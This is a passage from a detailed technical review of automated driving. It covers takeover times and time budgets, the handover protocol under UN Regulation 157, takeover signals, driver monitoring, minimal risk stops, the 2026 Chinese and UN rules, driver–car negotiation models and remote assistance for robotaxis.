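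Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues analysed used real cars. In their data, takeover times did not differ reliably with how realistic the simulator was. Liang and colleagues compare the overall mean of 2.72 seconds with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues present this difference as a warning about applying simulator results to the road.

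The gap between manufacturers' reports and simulator experiments may have more to do with the drivers than with the simulators. Manufacturers were testing prototypes, probably with trained staff who were watching the road, whereas simulator experiments often ask participants to read, watch videos or perform memory tasks.

Takeover times measured in simulators could also be too long or too short. Participants face no physical danger, which may make them slower. But they know a request is coming and often wait only a minute or so for it, which may make them faster than private drivers, who might go weeks without one. Zhang and colleagues think simulator studies probably identify correctly what makes drivers slower or faster, even if the number of seconds is wrong.

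### A time budget for each takeover

Drivers and situations vary so much that a fixed budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues propose calculating a new one for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has, after the first deliberate input, to finish braking or changing lanes. If the car allows 3 seconds for the driver to respond and a 6-second buffer, it must issue the takeover request 9 seconds before it reaches its limit.

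One proposal is that the quality of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Extra time helps at first but eventually brings no further gain in safety, and a very early request may look like a false alarm or tempt the driver to go back to watching a film. There is good evidence that takeovers improve with more time at first, but much less that they get worse when the budget is too long. Drivers who could choose among buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds liked 4 best, which fits the proposal, but in another experiment older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. The preference may depend on whether the driver is avoiding an obstacle or leaving a motorway as planned.

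Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from experiments that produced a recommended time budget. In eight of the eleven experiments listed, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. The six-second figure therefore depends a good deal on which budgets researchers chose to test.

#### Choosing the buffer

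*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator study of the buffer with 57 drivers. Each driver faced nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with varying traffic and memory tasks, and always had seven seconds before reaching a crash in the lane. Nobody collided, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and less satisfied drivers. Takeovers went best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. Drivers who had less than a second between that input and the end of their evasive manoeuvre tended to overreact.

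However, the researchers did not set the buffers directly. The budget was always seven seconds, so a driver had six seconds left only by responding within one. Quick responders may have been better drivers or had an easier situation, so giving a slow driver six extra seconds might not produce the same result. The design also could not test the falling side of the inverted U, because no buffer exceeded seven seconds.

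After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. A rule based on their answers adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of 3 seconds or less and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. A driver predicted to respond in 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need 4 seconds would get 9.30.

The rule has an awkward drop at the threshold. A predicted time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, but a prediction of 3.1 seconds gives only 8.40, so a driver predicted to be slightly slower gets almost a second less. A smooth formula, such as the researchers' straight-line fit to the preferences, would avoid this.

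The rule came closer than a fixed seven seconds to the time budgets drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, since drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds and a longer fixed budget might have done as well. The rule was also tested against preferences from the same experiment that produced it, and nobody drove with an adaptive budget.

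#### Predicting the takeover time

The machine-learning model by Ayoub and colleagues builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. Its seven inputs are urgency, time budget, age, whether the driver is holding a device, whether the takeover request includes a visual signal, how realistic the simulator is, and whether other road users matter. On conditions held back from training, its typical error was 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 seconds for ordinary linear regression and about 1.2 seconds for guessing the overall average every time.

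These are errors in predicting a group's average, but a car has to predict one person's time. In Körber's experiment, individual times typically differed from their group's average by about another second. A car could predict more accurately with information the model lacks, such as where the driver is looking and how that driver has responded before. Sensors can already detect whether hands are on the wheel, but Liang and colleagues regard estimates from gaze and heart rate as less mature.

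Underestimating a driver's takeover time is more dangerous than overestimating it by the same amount, so a car should plan for a slow response instead of the most likely one. The buffer can absorb some of the error, but each second used this way leaves one less for braking or changing lanes.

The car also has to detect a problem early enough to give the driver time to take over. To give even a quick driver 8.35 seconds at 130 km/h, it must recognise a stopped vehicle about 300 metres ahead. When another car suddenly cuts in, there isn't that much time, and Liang and colleagues leave these cases to an immediate takeover request or evasive action by the car.

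## How a handover is signalled, and what happens if nobody responds

A takeover request has to reach a driver who may be watching a film, and the car needs a plan in case the driver doesn't respond. Engineers deal with both by treating the handover as a protocol, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them.

### One handover, state by state

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot, sets out a detailed protocol of this kind. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, which the table follows, allows up to 130 km/h.

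| State | What leads to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Every new start of the engine | The driver drives |
| Available | Driver seated, belted and able to take over; road, weather and self-checks in order | The driver may switch the system on |
| Active | A deliberate action by the driver | The car drives, and a signal near the driver's line of sight shows this |
| Request issued | The car nears a limit, detects a failure or finds the driver unavailable | Visual signal plus sound or vibration; films on the car's own screens stop; the car drives on |
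| Request escalated | At most 4 seconds after the request | Stronger warnings, including vibration if the car is moving |
| Driver confirmed | The driver holds the wheel and is attentive, or overrides the system | The system switches off |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | No response, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request | Hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a stop |
| Stopped | The car is stationary | The car stays put until someone drives it, and the system stays off until the next engine start |

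A severe failure allows the car to skip the ten seconds and start the manoeuvre at once.

The timing of the request depends on whether the car knows about the problem in advance. If its route is about to leave the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds before it brakes, and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the manoeuvre. The request must come at least 524 metres ahead at that speed, or 201 metres ahead at 60 km/h. The car issues the request for unexpected problems, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a truck, as soon as it detects them.

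Regulation 157 also requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system is allowed to operate at. In many takeover experiments, a driver who does nothing hits the obstacle, but under the regulation the car should stop even if the driver responds slowly, provided its sensors have detected the obstacle.

To complete a takeover, the driver must hold the wheel and the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, either because they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors or because their head movements are directed at the driving task. The driver can also switch the system off by turning the wheel hard enough and for long enough, or by braking while holding the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows as the driver wishes but keeps steering and issues a takeover request. Without this rule, a startled driver who stamped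 on the brake would leave nobody steering.

### Sound, light, vibration and scent

Yoon and colleagues compared seven kinds of takeover request in urgent situations with little traffic. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times:

| Signal | Driver in a phone conversation (s) | Driver watching a video (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
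| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers took an average of 2.37 seconds to respond to a single signal and 2.06 seconds to a pair, a difference of about 11 metres of travel at 130 km/h. A third signal brought no further gain. Individual times typically varied by about a second around each average, so the choice of signal matters less than differences between drivers. The results support the UN rule that a visual signal must never be used alone. They provide little evidence about adding vibration after four seconds, because escalation is meant for people who missed the first signals, and most of these drivers had responded by then.

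*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* tested whether a peppermint scent could support the usual beep. Eighteen people supervised a simulated car at 90 km/h until a beep signalled them to take over, with a stationary vehicle ahead. In one condition they heard only the beep. In another, an experimenter released the scent with the beep. In the third, the scent was released three seconds before the beep, because people in a pilot test took about three seconds to notice it.

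| | Beep only | Scent with the beep | Scent 3 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time (s) | 3.78 | 3.18 | 2.12 |
| Collisions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |
| Drivers who recalled the scent | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 8 |

The group given the early scent was faster, but the last row shows that only two of its eight drivers recalled smelling anything, so the scent probably does not explain the difference. Equipment faults lost 21 of the 54 planned takeovers. Each arrangement also had its own fixed driving scenario, which could have produced the differences between groups. The researchers treat the results as ideas for a better experiment.

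Drivers rated the scent with the beep as more effective and less annoying than the beep alone, but the combination did not reduce collisions. The scent also lingered, so the researchers had to air the room for at least five minutes before the next drive. A car cannot clear or repeat a smell in the seconds a takeover lasts.

### Early notices and explanations

A two-stage request starts with a notice, such as "watch the road", followed by the command to take over. The notice gives the driver time to put down a book and look around before having to act. Research on such requests has focused on how long the interval between the notice and the command should be. Very early notices are easy to ignore or mistake for false alarms.

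A notice followed by a command to take over works well for a motorway exit, which the car knows about minutes ahead, but badly for a sudden obstacle. If the car detects the obstacle nine seconds before its limit, a three-second notice leaves only six seconds after the command. Regulation 157 requires two stages in one case, when the car can no longer confirm that the driver is available. The car must first give a distinctive warning, then issue the takeover request if the warning has continued for 15 seconds.

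A request can also include its reason, such as a closed lane. The United Nations list of what the car must indicate to the driver includes system failures, but not the reason for any other request. There is a case for adding it, since a louder alarm would not have alerted the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment to the cars approaching in the next lane. But a three-second spoken explanation uses almost a third of the ten-second minimum, so explanations probably belong in an early notice, followed by a short, unmistakable command.

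### Can the driver take over?

Monitoring at Level 2 checks whether the driver is watching the road. A Level 3 driver may look elsewhere, so the car has to judge whether someone who is reading could stop and drive. The simplest conditions in Regulation 157 require the car to issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt.

The car must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, each within the last 30 seconds. Blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the car's controls all count. If the car has fewer than two, it must warn the driver immediately and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

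These limits add up. If a driver falls asleep just after last showing signs of being available, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for another 15, and wait 10 more before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car is still driving itself during that time, so the danger is that it meets a problem it cannot handle before it has stopped. A maker can use shorter intervals, and a camera that recognises closed eyes should need far less than 30 seconds to detect that the driver is asleep.

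China will apply similar limits from July 2027 under its mandatory standard GB 44721—2026. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explained the monitoring requirement to 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. A Level 3 car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted, and judge the driver's ability from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, over periods of no more than 30 seconds. Requiring a second indicator is useful because a driver reading a phone in their lap may hold their head at the same angle as one who has nodded off.

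The two Level 3 models in China's pilot programme already work this way. According to 环球网 (2025), drivers may look away from the road, but they may not keep their eyes closed for long, leave the seat or undo the belt. If they do, the car issues a takeover request.

None of these checks measures how well the driver will drive. Tomzig and colleagues' study of drivers who had been asleep showed that a normal response time does not guarantee a good takeover. A camera can easily detect closed eyes, but it cannot directly measure whether a driver who has just opened them has understood the traffic. If there is serious doubt about whether the driver is ready, it is safer for the car to keep driving while it can and to stop before it reaches its limit.

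### Returning the steering in steps

In an abrupt handover, the motor stops steering as soon as the car has confirmed the driver. In a gradual one, the motor's authority falls over a few seconds. The spring model of haptic shared control shows the difference. Suppose a bend needs 10° of steering. The motor aims for 10° with a stiffness of 6, and a driver who has lost the feel of the car aims for 6° with a stiffness of 2, so the wheel settles at 9°.

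If the motor switches off, the wheel drops to 6° almost at once and the car runs wide. If the motor's stiffness first falls to 2, the wheel moves to 8°, and the driver can feel the car drifting and steer more while the motor still helps steer.

A gradual handover is meant to reduce after-effects like those in the Delft lane-keeping experiment, where drivers strayed further in a bend after strong guidance switched off without warning. Those drivers had been holding the wheel throughout, so someone who has been watching films for half an hour may do worse. The experiment did not test fading the guidance out, so it cannot show how much a gradual handover would reduce these after-effects.

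The experiment by George and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two forms of transfer. Shared steering performed somewhat better than a motor that cut out when the driver intervened. But the drivers in the experiment had to correct a fault with no takeover request, and the motor in the shared mode never faded out.

Gradual handover also has a drawback in an emergency, because the fading motor still pulls towards its old path and a driver who needs to swerve must first overcome it. An abrupt switch makes more sense when the driver is already steering hard, and a gradual one on a planned motorway exit, where there is time. Regulation 157 permits a corrective steering function to reduce its support gradually after the system has switched off, so that the driver gets used to steering again.

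### Who is driving now?

Mode confusion occurs when a driver believes the car is driving and it is not, or the reverse. It can begin when the driver hands over control, for example if a driver presses the button in fog and picks up a phone out of habit, not noticing that the system has refused to start. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to show when it has refused to take over, as well as when it has taken over. The system is off at the start of every journey and can become active only after a deliberate action by the driver.

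In George and colleagues' traded mode, by contrast, a driver could hand the steering back to the motor just by relaxing for a second.

A system can also switch off without the driver noticing, as the simpler bandwidth system did in the Delft experiment. If a Level 3 driver accidentally pressed the off switch while reading, nobody would be controlling the car. The UN rules therefore require protection against accidental presses, such as a double press or a long press, and the car must make sure that the driver has hold of the steering when the system switches off.

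The most confusing case may be a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3. If it dropped from Level 3 to Level 2, it would go on steering and keeping its distance as before, but the driver would suddenly have to watch the road. Under Regulation 157, when the Level 3 system switches off, no other function that continuously steers the car or controls its speed may start automatically. The driver gets the whole driving task back and has to switch on the Level 2 system separately to use it.

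The exception for corrective steering fits poorly with this rule. A driver who still feels steering assistance has some reason to think the car is in control, even though the display shows otherwise. Assistance that fades out over a few seconds is unlikely to mislead anyone for long, but a longer fade would recreate the problem the ban is meant to prevent.

### Stopping when nobody responds

If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on its hazard lights. It aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and at that rate stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds. It may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver, who can still take over at any point.

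Where the car stops is more contentious. The car must choose the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Only systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

Critics object that a Level 3 car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. BlueCruise and its drivers failed to detect this kind of obstacle in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

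The danger of stopping in lane depends mostly on how fast the traffic behind is moving. In a jam at 40 km/h, another stationary car is not unusual, so the UN's lenient rule for slow systems is reasonable. Stopping in lane is much harder to justify on an open motorway at night, so the rule for faster systems requires them to be able to change lanes.

Changing lanes is also risky, because the car has to find a gap. If it detects nobody in the next lane, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, approaching at up to 160 km/h. The car should not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. To move into a slower lane, a car doing 100 km/h needs about 50 metres of clear road behind it, even if the other driver brakes as soon as the move begins. A car that has already slowed to 60 km/h needs about 110 metres. Braking early therefore makes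 it harder to reach the shoulder, and a car with working sensors is better off changing lanes before it slows down.

China has chosen a stricter goal. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the draft published in February 2026 would have a Level 3 car move out of traffic before stopping. Sun describes the final standard's aim as a safe stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. In 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology welcomes the requirement to pull over instead of stopping in the middle of the road.

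Pulling over is better where possible, but some bridges and tunnels have no shoulder, and a car whose steering has failed cannot reach one. Backup systems can deal with steering failure. Changan's pilot model duplicates seven systems, including steering, braking and power, so that it can still stop safely after a single failure. This adds cost to a feature that Mercedes and BMW have already found hard to sell.

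Allowing a car to stop in its lane as a last resort may be safer than requiring it to drive on. A car that has lost a sensor or reached the end of its operating domain, with nobody responding, cannot safely continue until a lay-by appears. But the UN wording leaves the manufacturer to judge which reachable place is safest, and does not specify how far a working car should drive to find a shoulder before it stops in traffic.

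### The new rules of 2026

China approved the mandatory standard GB 44721—2026 on 30 July 2026 and made the final text public by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). It applies to Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, but not to automated parking. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard, so makers will need to comply with it to sell these systems in China.

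The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the authorities will check this through a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety file, and independent tests in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. Makers must also explain to users what the system cannot do and when the user's role changes, both in the manual and on the car's display or a website.

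The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN Regulation requires makers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

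The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that WP.29 might amend at the same June session. In November, seven parties including China, the European Union and the United States proposed a second phase of work on the global rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

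## How driver and car choose a manoeuvre together

A takeover returns the whole driving task to the driver, even if the car was missing only one fact, such as whether the vehicle blocking its lane has broken down or is about to drive on. The driver and car can instead share tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake, while the car keeps steering and controlling its speed.

### Commanding a manoeuvre

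In a design called Conduct-by-Wire, the driver selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the automated car performs it. In a related design, H-mode, the driver uses a haptic interface to switch between levels of automation during the trip.

Rothfuß's thesis *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2022) explains that manoeuvre commands are meant to keep drivers attentive to the road without making them steer. However, drivers have to stay involved almost all the time, which removes much of the appeal of a car that drives itself. Command-based designs also make little use of the information the car has, for instance about a traffic jam beyond the next junction.

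### Asking the driver

In *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), Walch, Sieber and colleagues proposed that the car should drive alone and consult the driver only when it reaches a limit or is unsure. Their example is a stationary car on a country road. A person can usually see whether the cause is an accident, a breakdown or bad parking, but the automated car detects only a stationary object. It alerts the driver, explains the problem and offers choices, such as passing the obstacle or turning off before it, then carries out the one the driver picks. If the driver rejects them all or doesn't answer, the automated car issues a takeover request, and if that also fails, it stops.

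The driver can supply approval as well as judgement. When a hill hides oncoming traffic from the sensors, the driver could watch the road and approve overtaking. The car could also prompt the driver for preferences, such as whether to take a bumpy shortcut or a long detour around a traffic jam.

Thirty-two people, 26 of them students, tried the idea in a simulator. They watched film trailers while the car drove at 80 km/h. When the car was 200 metres from a broken-down vehicle, the system showed a warning for four seconds and began slowing to 40 km/h, which gave the driver 18 seconds in all. It then asked the driver what to do, on a screen in the centre console and by voice. Each person met this situation 12 times. In a third of the trials, a sign closed the side road and every manoeuvre the car proposed would have broken traffic rules, so the correct response was to take over.

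Participants accepted legal proposals in 238 of 256 trials (93%), and 26 of the 32 said they preferred this to handling the situation themselves. They also accepted illegal proposals in 19 of 128 trials (15%), although the researchers had warned them that the car might make such proposals. Three of the ten people who did so had trouble interpreting the sign. Walch and colleagues recommend that the car help drivers assess the scene, for instance by highlighting road signs. Highlighting helps only with signs the car has detected, and a car that had interpreted this one correctly would not have proposed the turn.

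The answers were also slow, taking 10 to 11 seconds on average after the question appeared. Together with the four-second warning, this left roughly three of the 18 seconds, about as long as an average driver needs for the takeover alone. Touch was about a second faster than speech, though more people preferred speech, and a third option added about 0.4 seconds. The experiment had no comparison group that received only takeover requests, so it shows that people will use such questions and like them, but not that asking is safer than handing over control.

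### Who starts the lane change

At Level 2, either the driver or the car can initiate a lane change. When the car initiates it, the car may need the driver's approval, or it may go ahead unless the driver vetoes the change. The difference matters most when the driver isn't paying attention, because a car that needs approval will stay in its lane, while one that doesn't will change lanes without the driver having checked the mirrors.

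UN Regulation 171 sets different requirements depending on whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a system that helps with a manoeuvre the driver has started does not have to ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. If the system starts it, the manufacturer must have designed the system to follow national traffic rules. The regulation states that full compliance may be unachievable for driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres, because traffic rules are complex and differ between countries. The driver is responsible in either case, and can therefore be answerable for an illegal lane change that the car chose.

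Regulators are still debating which manoeuvres a car may start by itself. The first series of amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), added provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for omitting some requests to hold the wheel. WP.29 also adopted a supplement that deletes references to system-initiated manoeuvres, to prevent misreading. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it did so because the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving these manoeuvres. Regulators amend several versions of the regulation in parallel, so what a car may do can depend on the version it was approved under.

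A March 2026 draft (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026) would again change the requirements for starting manoeuvres and would define a "highway-like road". The UN working party has also adopted a draft second series of amendments. Norway stated reservations, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The objection is reasonable, because a driver who neither steers nor chooses the manoeuvres has little left to do but is still responsible for them.

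### Should the car argue its case?

In all these designs, one side proposes or commands and the other accepts or refuses. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, argue for treating the car as an equal partner. Radar and links to other vehicles give it information about distant traffic that the driver cannot see. They say that showing all of this information would overload the driver, so the car should condense it into a preference and negotiate for it.

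If the car knows more about traffic than the driver, that is a good reason to give it some influence over the choice of manoeuvre. Giving it equal authority needs more justification, because the car must also weigh a late arrival or an uncomfortable manoeuvre roughly as the people on board would. Rothfuß assumes that neither side is consistently the better decision-maker and, on that basis, develops two models of how they could reach agreement.

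Both models limit the choice to a few options, ideally no more than four, because people can attend to only about four things at once. Neither side knows the other's preferences or can withdraw an offer.

### Negotiating with falling demands

In the adaptive negotiation model, each side gives every option a utility, a number for how much it values that option. Each also has a demand, the lowest utility it will currently settle for. Both start by offering their favourite. The demands fall as a deadline approaches, and each side offers another option once its demand drops to that option's utility. They agree as soon as one offers something the other has already offered.

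Suppose a car comes up behind a slow truck shortly before a bend.

| Option | Utility for the driver | Utility for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 10 | 1 |
| Overtake after the bend | 7 | 7 |
| Stay behind | 2 | 10 |

Both demands start at 10. If each falls by 1 a second, both reach 7 after three seconds, and the driver and the car agree to overtake after the bend.

If the driver's demand falls by 4 points a second, the driver offers within the first second to overtake after the bend, but the car's demand is still above 9. After two seconds the driver's demand is 2 and the car's is 8, so they agree to stay behind. Conceding quickly leaves the driver with 2 points instead of 7. If the driver never concedes, the car's demand reaches 1 after nine seconds, and the car agrees to overtake immediately.

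In the thesis, the demand follows a curve:

demand at time t = highest utility × (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

T is the deadline and ε is the concession rate. When ε is 1, the demand falls in a straight line, as in the ten-second example. The demand falls mostly early when ε is above 1 and mostly near the deadline when ε is below 1. At a rate of 0.2, the driver in the example would not offer the compromise until 7.9 seconds had passed.

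Each side tries to learn the other's rate. The car starts with a list of possible rates and preferences, all equally likely, and after each offer rules out those that would not have produced it. Silence is informative too, because a fast conceder would have made another offer by now. The car can then predict how the negotiation would end for each rate it might adopt itself, and it chooses the one that maximises

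final utility × β^(time until agreement)

where β, between 0 and 1, determines how much delay matters. Against the driver whose demand falls by 1 a second, the car can settle for 7 points after three seconds or hold out for 10 after eight. With β at 0.8 per second, these are worth 3.6 and 1.7, so the car settles. With β at 0.95, they are worth 6.0 and 6.6, and it holds out. The car adjusts its rate gradually, since a driver may be adapting at the same time and a fast-changing car would be hard to read.

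The model guarantees an agreement by the deadline, provided the driver and car never make new offers at exactly the same moment. Rothfuß suggests setting the car's lowest utility above zero, so that the car always gives way in the end and the driver makes the final decision. Rothfuß acknowledges in the thesis that a driver who works this out can win by waiting.

### Holding out while delay costs both

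The other model adapts the war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed in 1974 to describe conflicts between animals. Delay now carries a penalty for both sides that grows with time, and each side has to decide how long to hold out. With more than two options, there can be several rounds because each new offer starts another, hence the name "n-stage war of attrition".

How long a side holds out depends on its gap δ, the difference in utility between the option it is defending and the next one on its list. Waiting a moment longer adds to the cost of delay, but it saves δ if the other side gives in during that moment. The best time to give in, τ, is when the two balance. In the first stage this gives

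c(τ) = ∫₀^δ x · f(x) / (1 − F(x)) dx

Here c(t) is the cost of delay up to time t, f describes how likely the other side is to have a gap of each size, and F(x) is the probability that its gap is smaller than x.

The formula simplifies if each side models the other's gap as exponentially distributed with a mean of 4, and a delay of t seconds subtracts t²/8 points. The integral is then δ²/8, so each side waits one second for every point of its gap. In the overtaking example, both gaps are 3 points (10 minus 7), so both sides give in after three seconds.

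Now suppose the driver is in a hurry and values overtaking after the bend at only 4, which makes the driver's gap 6. The car gives in first, at three seconds, and offers to overtake after the bend. The driver still insists on overtaking now, so a new stage begins, in which the driver keeps the original limit of six seconds. The car's next gap is also 6, from 7 down to 1, and Rothfuß's formula for a side that has just conceded puts its new limit at 6.7 seconds after the start. The driver therefore gives in at six seconds, and they overtake after the bend. By then each side has lost 4.5 points to the delay, more than the 4 that the driver gets from the result.

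The calculation treats every stage as if it were the last. Rothfuß justifies this on the grounds that people in experiments reasoned only one to three steps ahead, and that every possible continuation is difficult to compute with more than three options. Given this assumption, the thesis proves that the strategies form a unique equilibrium, in which neither side can expect to do better by changing its own limit. The model does not guarantee an agreement by any fixed time, so the designer has to decide whether the driver or the car prevails if they don't reach one.

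### Do people concede like this?

Rothfuß compared both models with the behaviour of 27 people in a computer game. Each person chose among four buttons worth between 1 and 7 points, while a program with different, hidden preferences did the same. The player scored only if player and program agreed within 12 seconds. Three people did not play for the highest score, which left 24.

Most people conceded late. In the rounds with enough offers for a full analysis, the average concession rate was about 0.2, and several people habitually made their second offer in the final second. Both models could reproduce the timing, and the largest error in each round averaged about 0.4 seconds.

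This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. For the war of attrition, Rothfuß fitted two parameters separately to each round, and each round contained only two or three concessions, so a good match was almost guaranteed. With a single cost curve for all participants, the average largest error rose to 4.4 seconds in a 12-second game. A car could not rely on a model of a typical driver and would have to learn how each driver behaves.

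Learning is easier if a person's habits are stable. About four in five participants did not measurably change their concession rate when the point values or the program's behaviour changed. But they played each type of round only three times, which is too few to detect modest changes.

### The simulator experiment

Rothfuß then tested the models in a simulated automated car with 33 people (27 men, average age 29). They rode through a street grid of 12 by 8 junctions and tried to reach the opposite corner as quickly as possible. At each junction, the participant and the car had to settle on turning left, turning right or going straight ahead.

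Neither the participant nor the automated car had complete information. The participant could see the traffic at the next junction, where each type of vehicle caused a known delay, from 3.6 seconds for a car to 29 for a truck. The automated car had data on delays throughout the grid, but its data for the next junction was sometimes wrong. After a three-second countdown, the participant chose a direction on a touchscreen, the car showed its own, and both could then offer alternatives for up to nine seconds.

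Everyone drove with four designs, in varying order.

| Design | What the car does | Who decides if they disagree at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Makes a suggestion and drops it if the driver differs | Driver |
| Automation leads | Keeps to its own choice | Car |
| Negotiation model | Lowers its demand and adapts to the driver | Driver |
| War of attrition | Holds out for a calculated time, then concedes | Car |

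Participants lost significantly less time in traffic with either model than with either fixed-leader design. The two models did not differ reliably. The thesis reports a borderline difference between the two fixed-leader designs in its table (p = 0.042) but no difference in its discussion.

People were also more satisfied with the models, trusted the car's decisions more and found the interaction more intuitive. They described the car that always led as "too dominant" and criticised the one that always followed for "taking no responsibility". The human-led design scored higher than both models only on transparency, as Rothfuß had expected, because a driver with sole authority always knows the outcome.

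The set-up made cooperation likely to perform best because each side had information that the other lacked, and a design in which one side always prevailed would waste some of it. The models also added a signal of how strongly the car objected. If the car gave way early, little was probably at stake, while if it held out, it probably had information about a long delay ahead. The car that always followed the driver dropped its suggestion at once, so the driver couldn't tell a serious objection from a mild one.

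A simpler design, in which the car displays how long it expects each direction to take and leaves the decision to the driver, might have conveyed the same information. Rothfuß left out this kind of decision support, arguing that the choices were clear enough without it, but comparing the two designs would show whether the bargaining itself helps.

The ratings are also hard to separate from the results, because participants saw after every junction how much time they had lost, and those who lost less were more satisfied. The statistical test treated one person's four drives as if they came from four different people, though the differences were large enough that this probably doesn't matter. Rothfus, Worner and colleagues (2023) call the work a first experimental evaluation, which is a more accurate description than their title, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism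 and Autonomy*.

### Does traffic leave time to negotiate?

Rothfuß recommends three seconds per option and regards the method as unsuitable for highly time-critical situations. Three options take nine seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 250 metres and the gap to an oncoming vehicle at the same speed shrinks by 500 metres. Overtaking may become impossible before the driver and car have agreed on it.

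Both models assume that utilities do not change over time, which suits choosing a route much better than choosing a gap in oncoming traffic. Rothfuß also worked on changing utilities in an evasive-manoeuvre scenario, but left them out of these models because they make it harder to guarantee an agreement and to learn the other side's behaviour.

A driver also has to notice that a negotiation has begun. In another of Rothfuß's experiments, operators of a simulated rescue robot negotiated with its software over who should control it. One said that someone concentrating on the task might miss a negotiation, and at least four wanted more direct and immediate influence, for instance when they themselves asked for control.

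A car can sometimes slow down to gain time to consult the driver. In Walch and colleagues' simulator, the last 200 metres would have taken nine seconds at 80 km/h, and braking to 40 km/h doubled that. On a busy motorway, braking so sharply would endanger the traffic behind.

Negotiation is therefore best suited to decisions that the car can foresee, such as a turn several hundred metres ahead or the choice of lane for an exit. For overtaking on a two-way road, the car should remove options it considers unsafe before negotiation starts. Otherwise, the stubborn driver in the example gets to overtake now after nine seconds, even if the car rated that option at 1 because a truck is coming and not because it uses more energy. If time runs out, the safe default is to stay behind, whichever side wanted it, but neither model includes this rule.

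## Remote human help for cars at Level 4

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver and may have no passengers, so when its software can't determine how to handle a situation such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to staff in a remote office, sometimes on another continent. Each staff member helps many cars in turn.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

In remote assistance, a person outside the vehicle gives it information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. The person may draw a path, as long as the car decides whether to follow it. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates over the network, performing some or all of the dynamic driving task. Remote monitoring means watching a car without waiting for it to ask for help.

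In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise and that its design prevents anyone from steering, braking or accelerating a truck remotely. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility also ruled out remote driving. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, whereas Zoox monitors its fleet but gives advice only on request.

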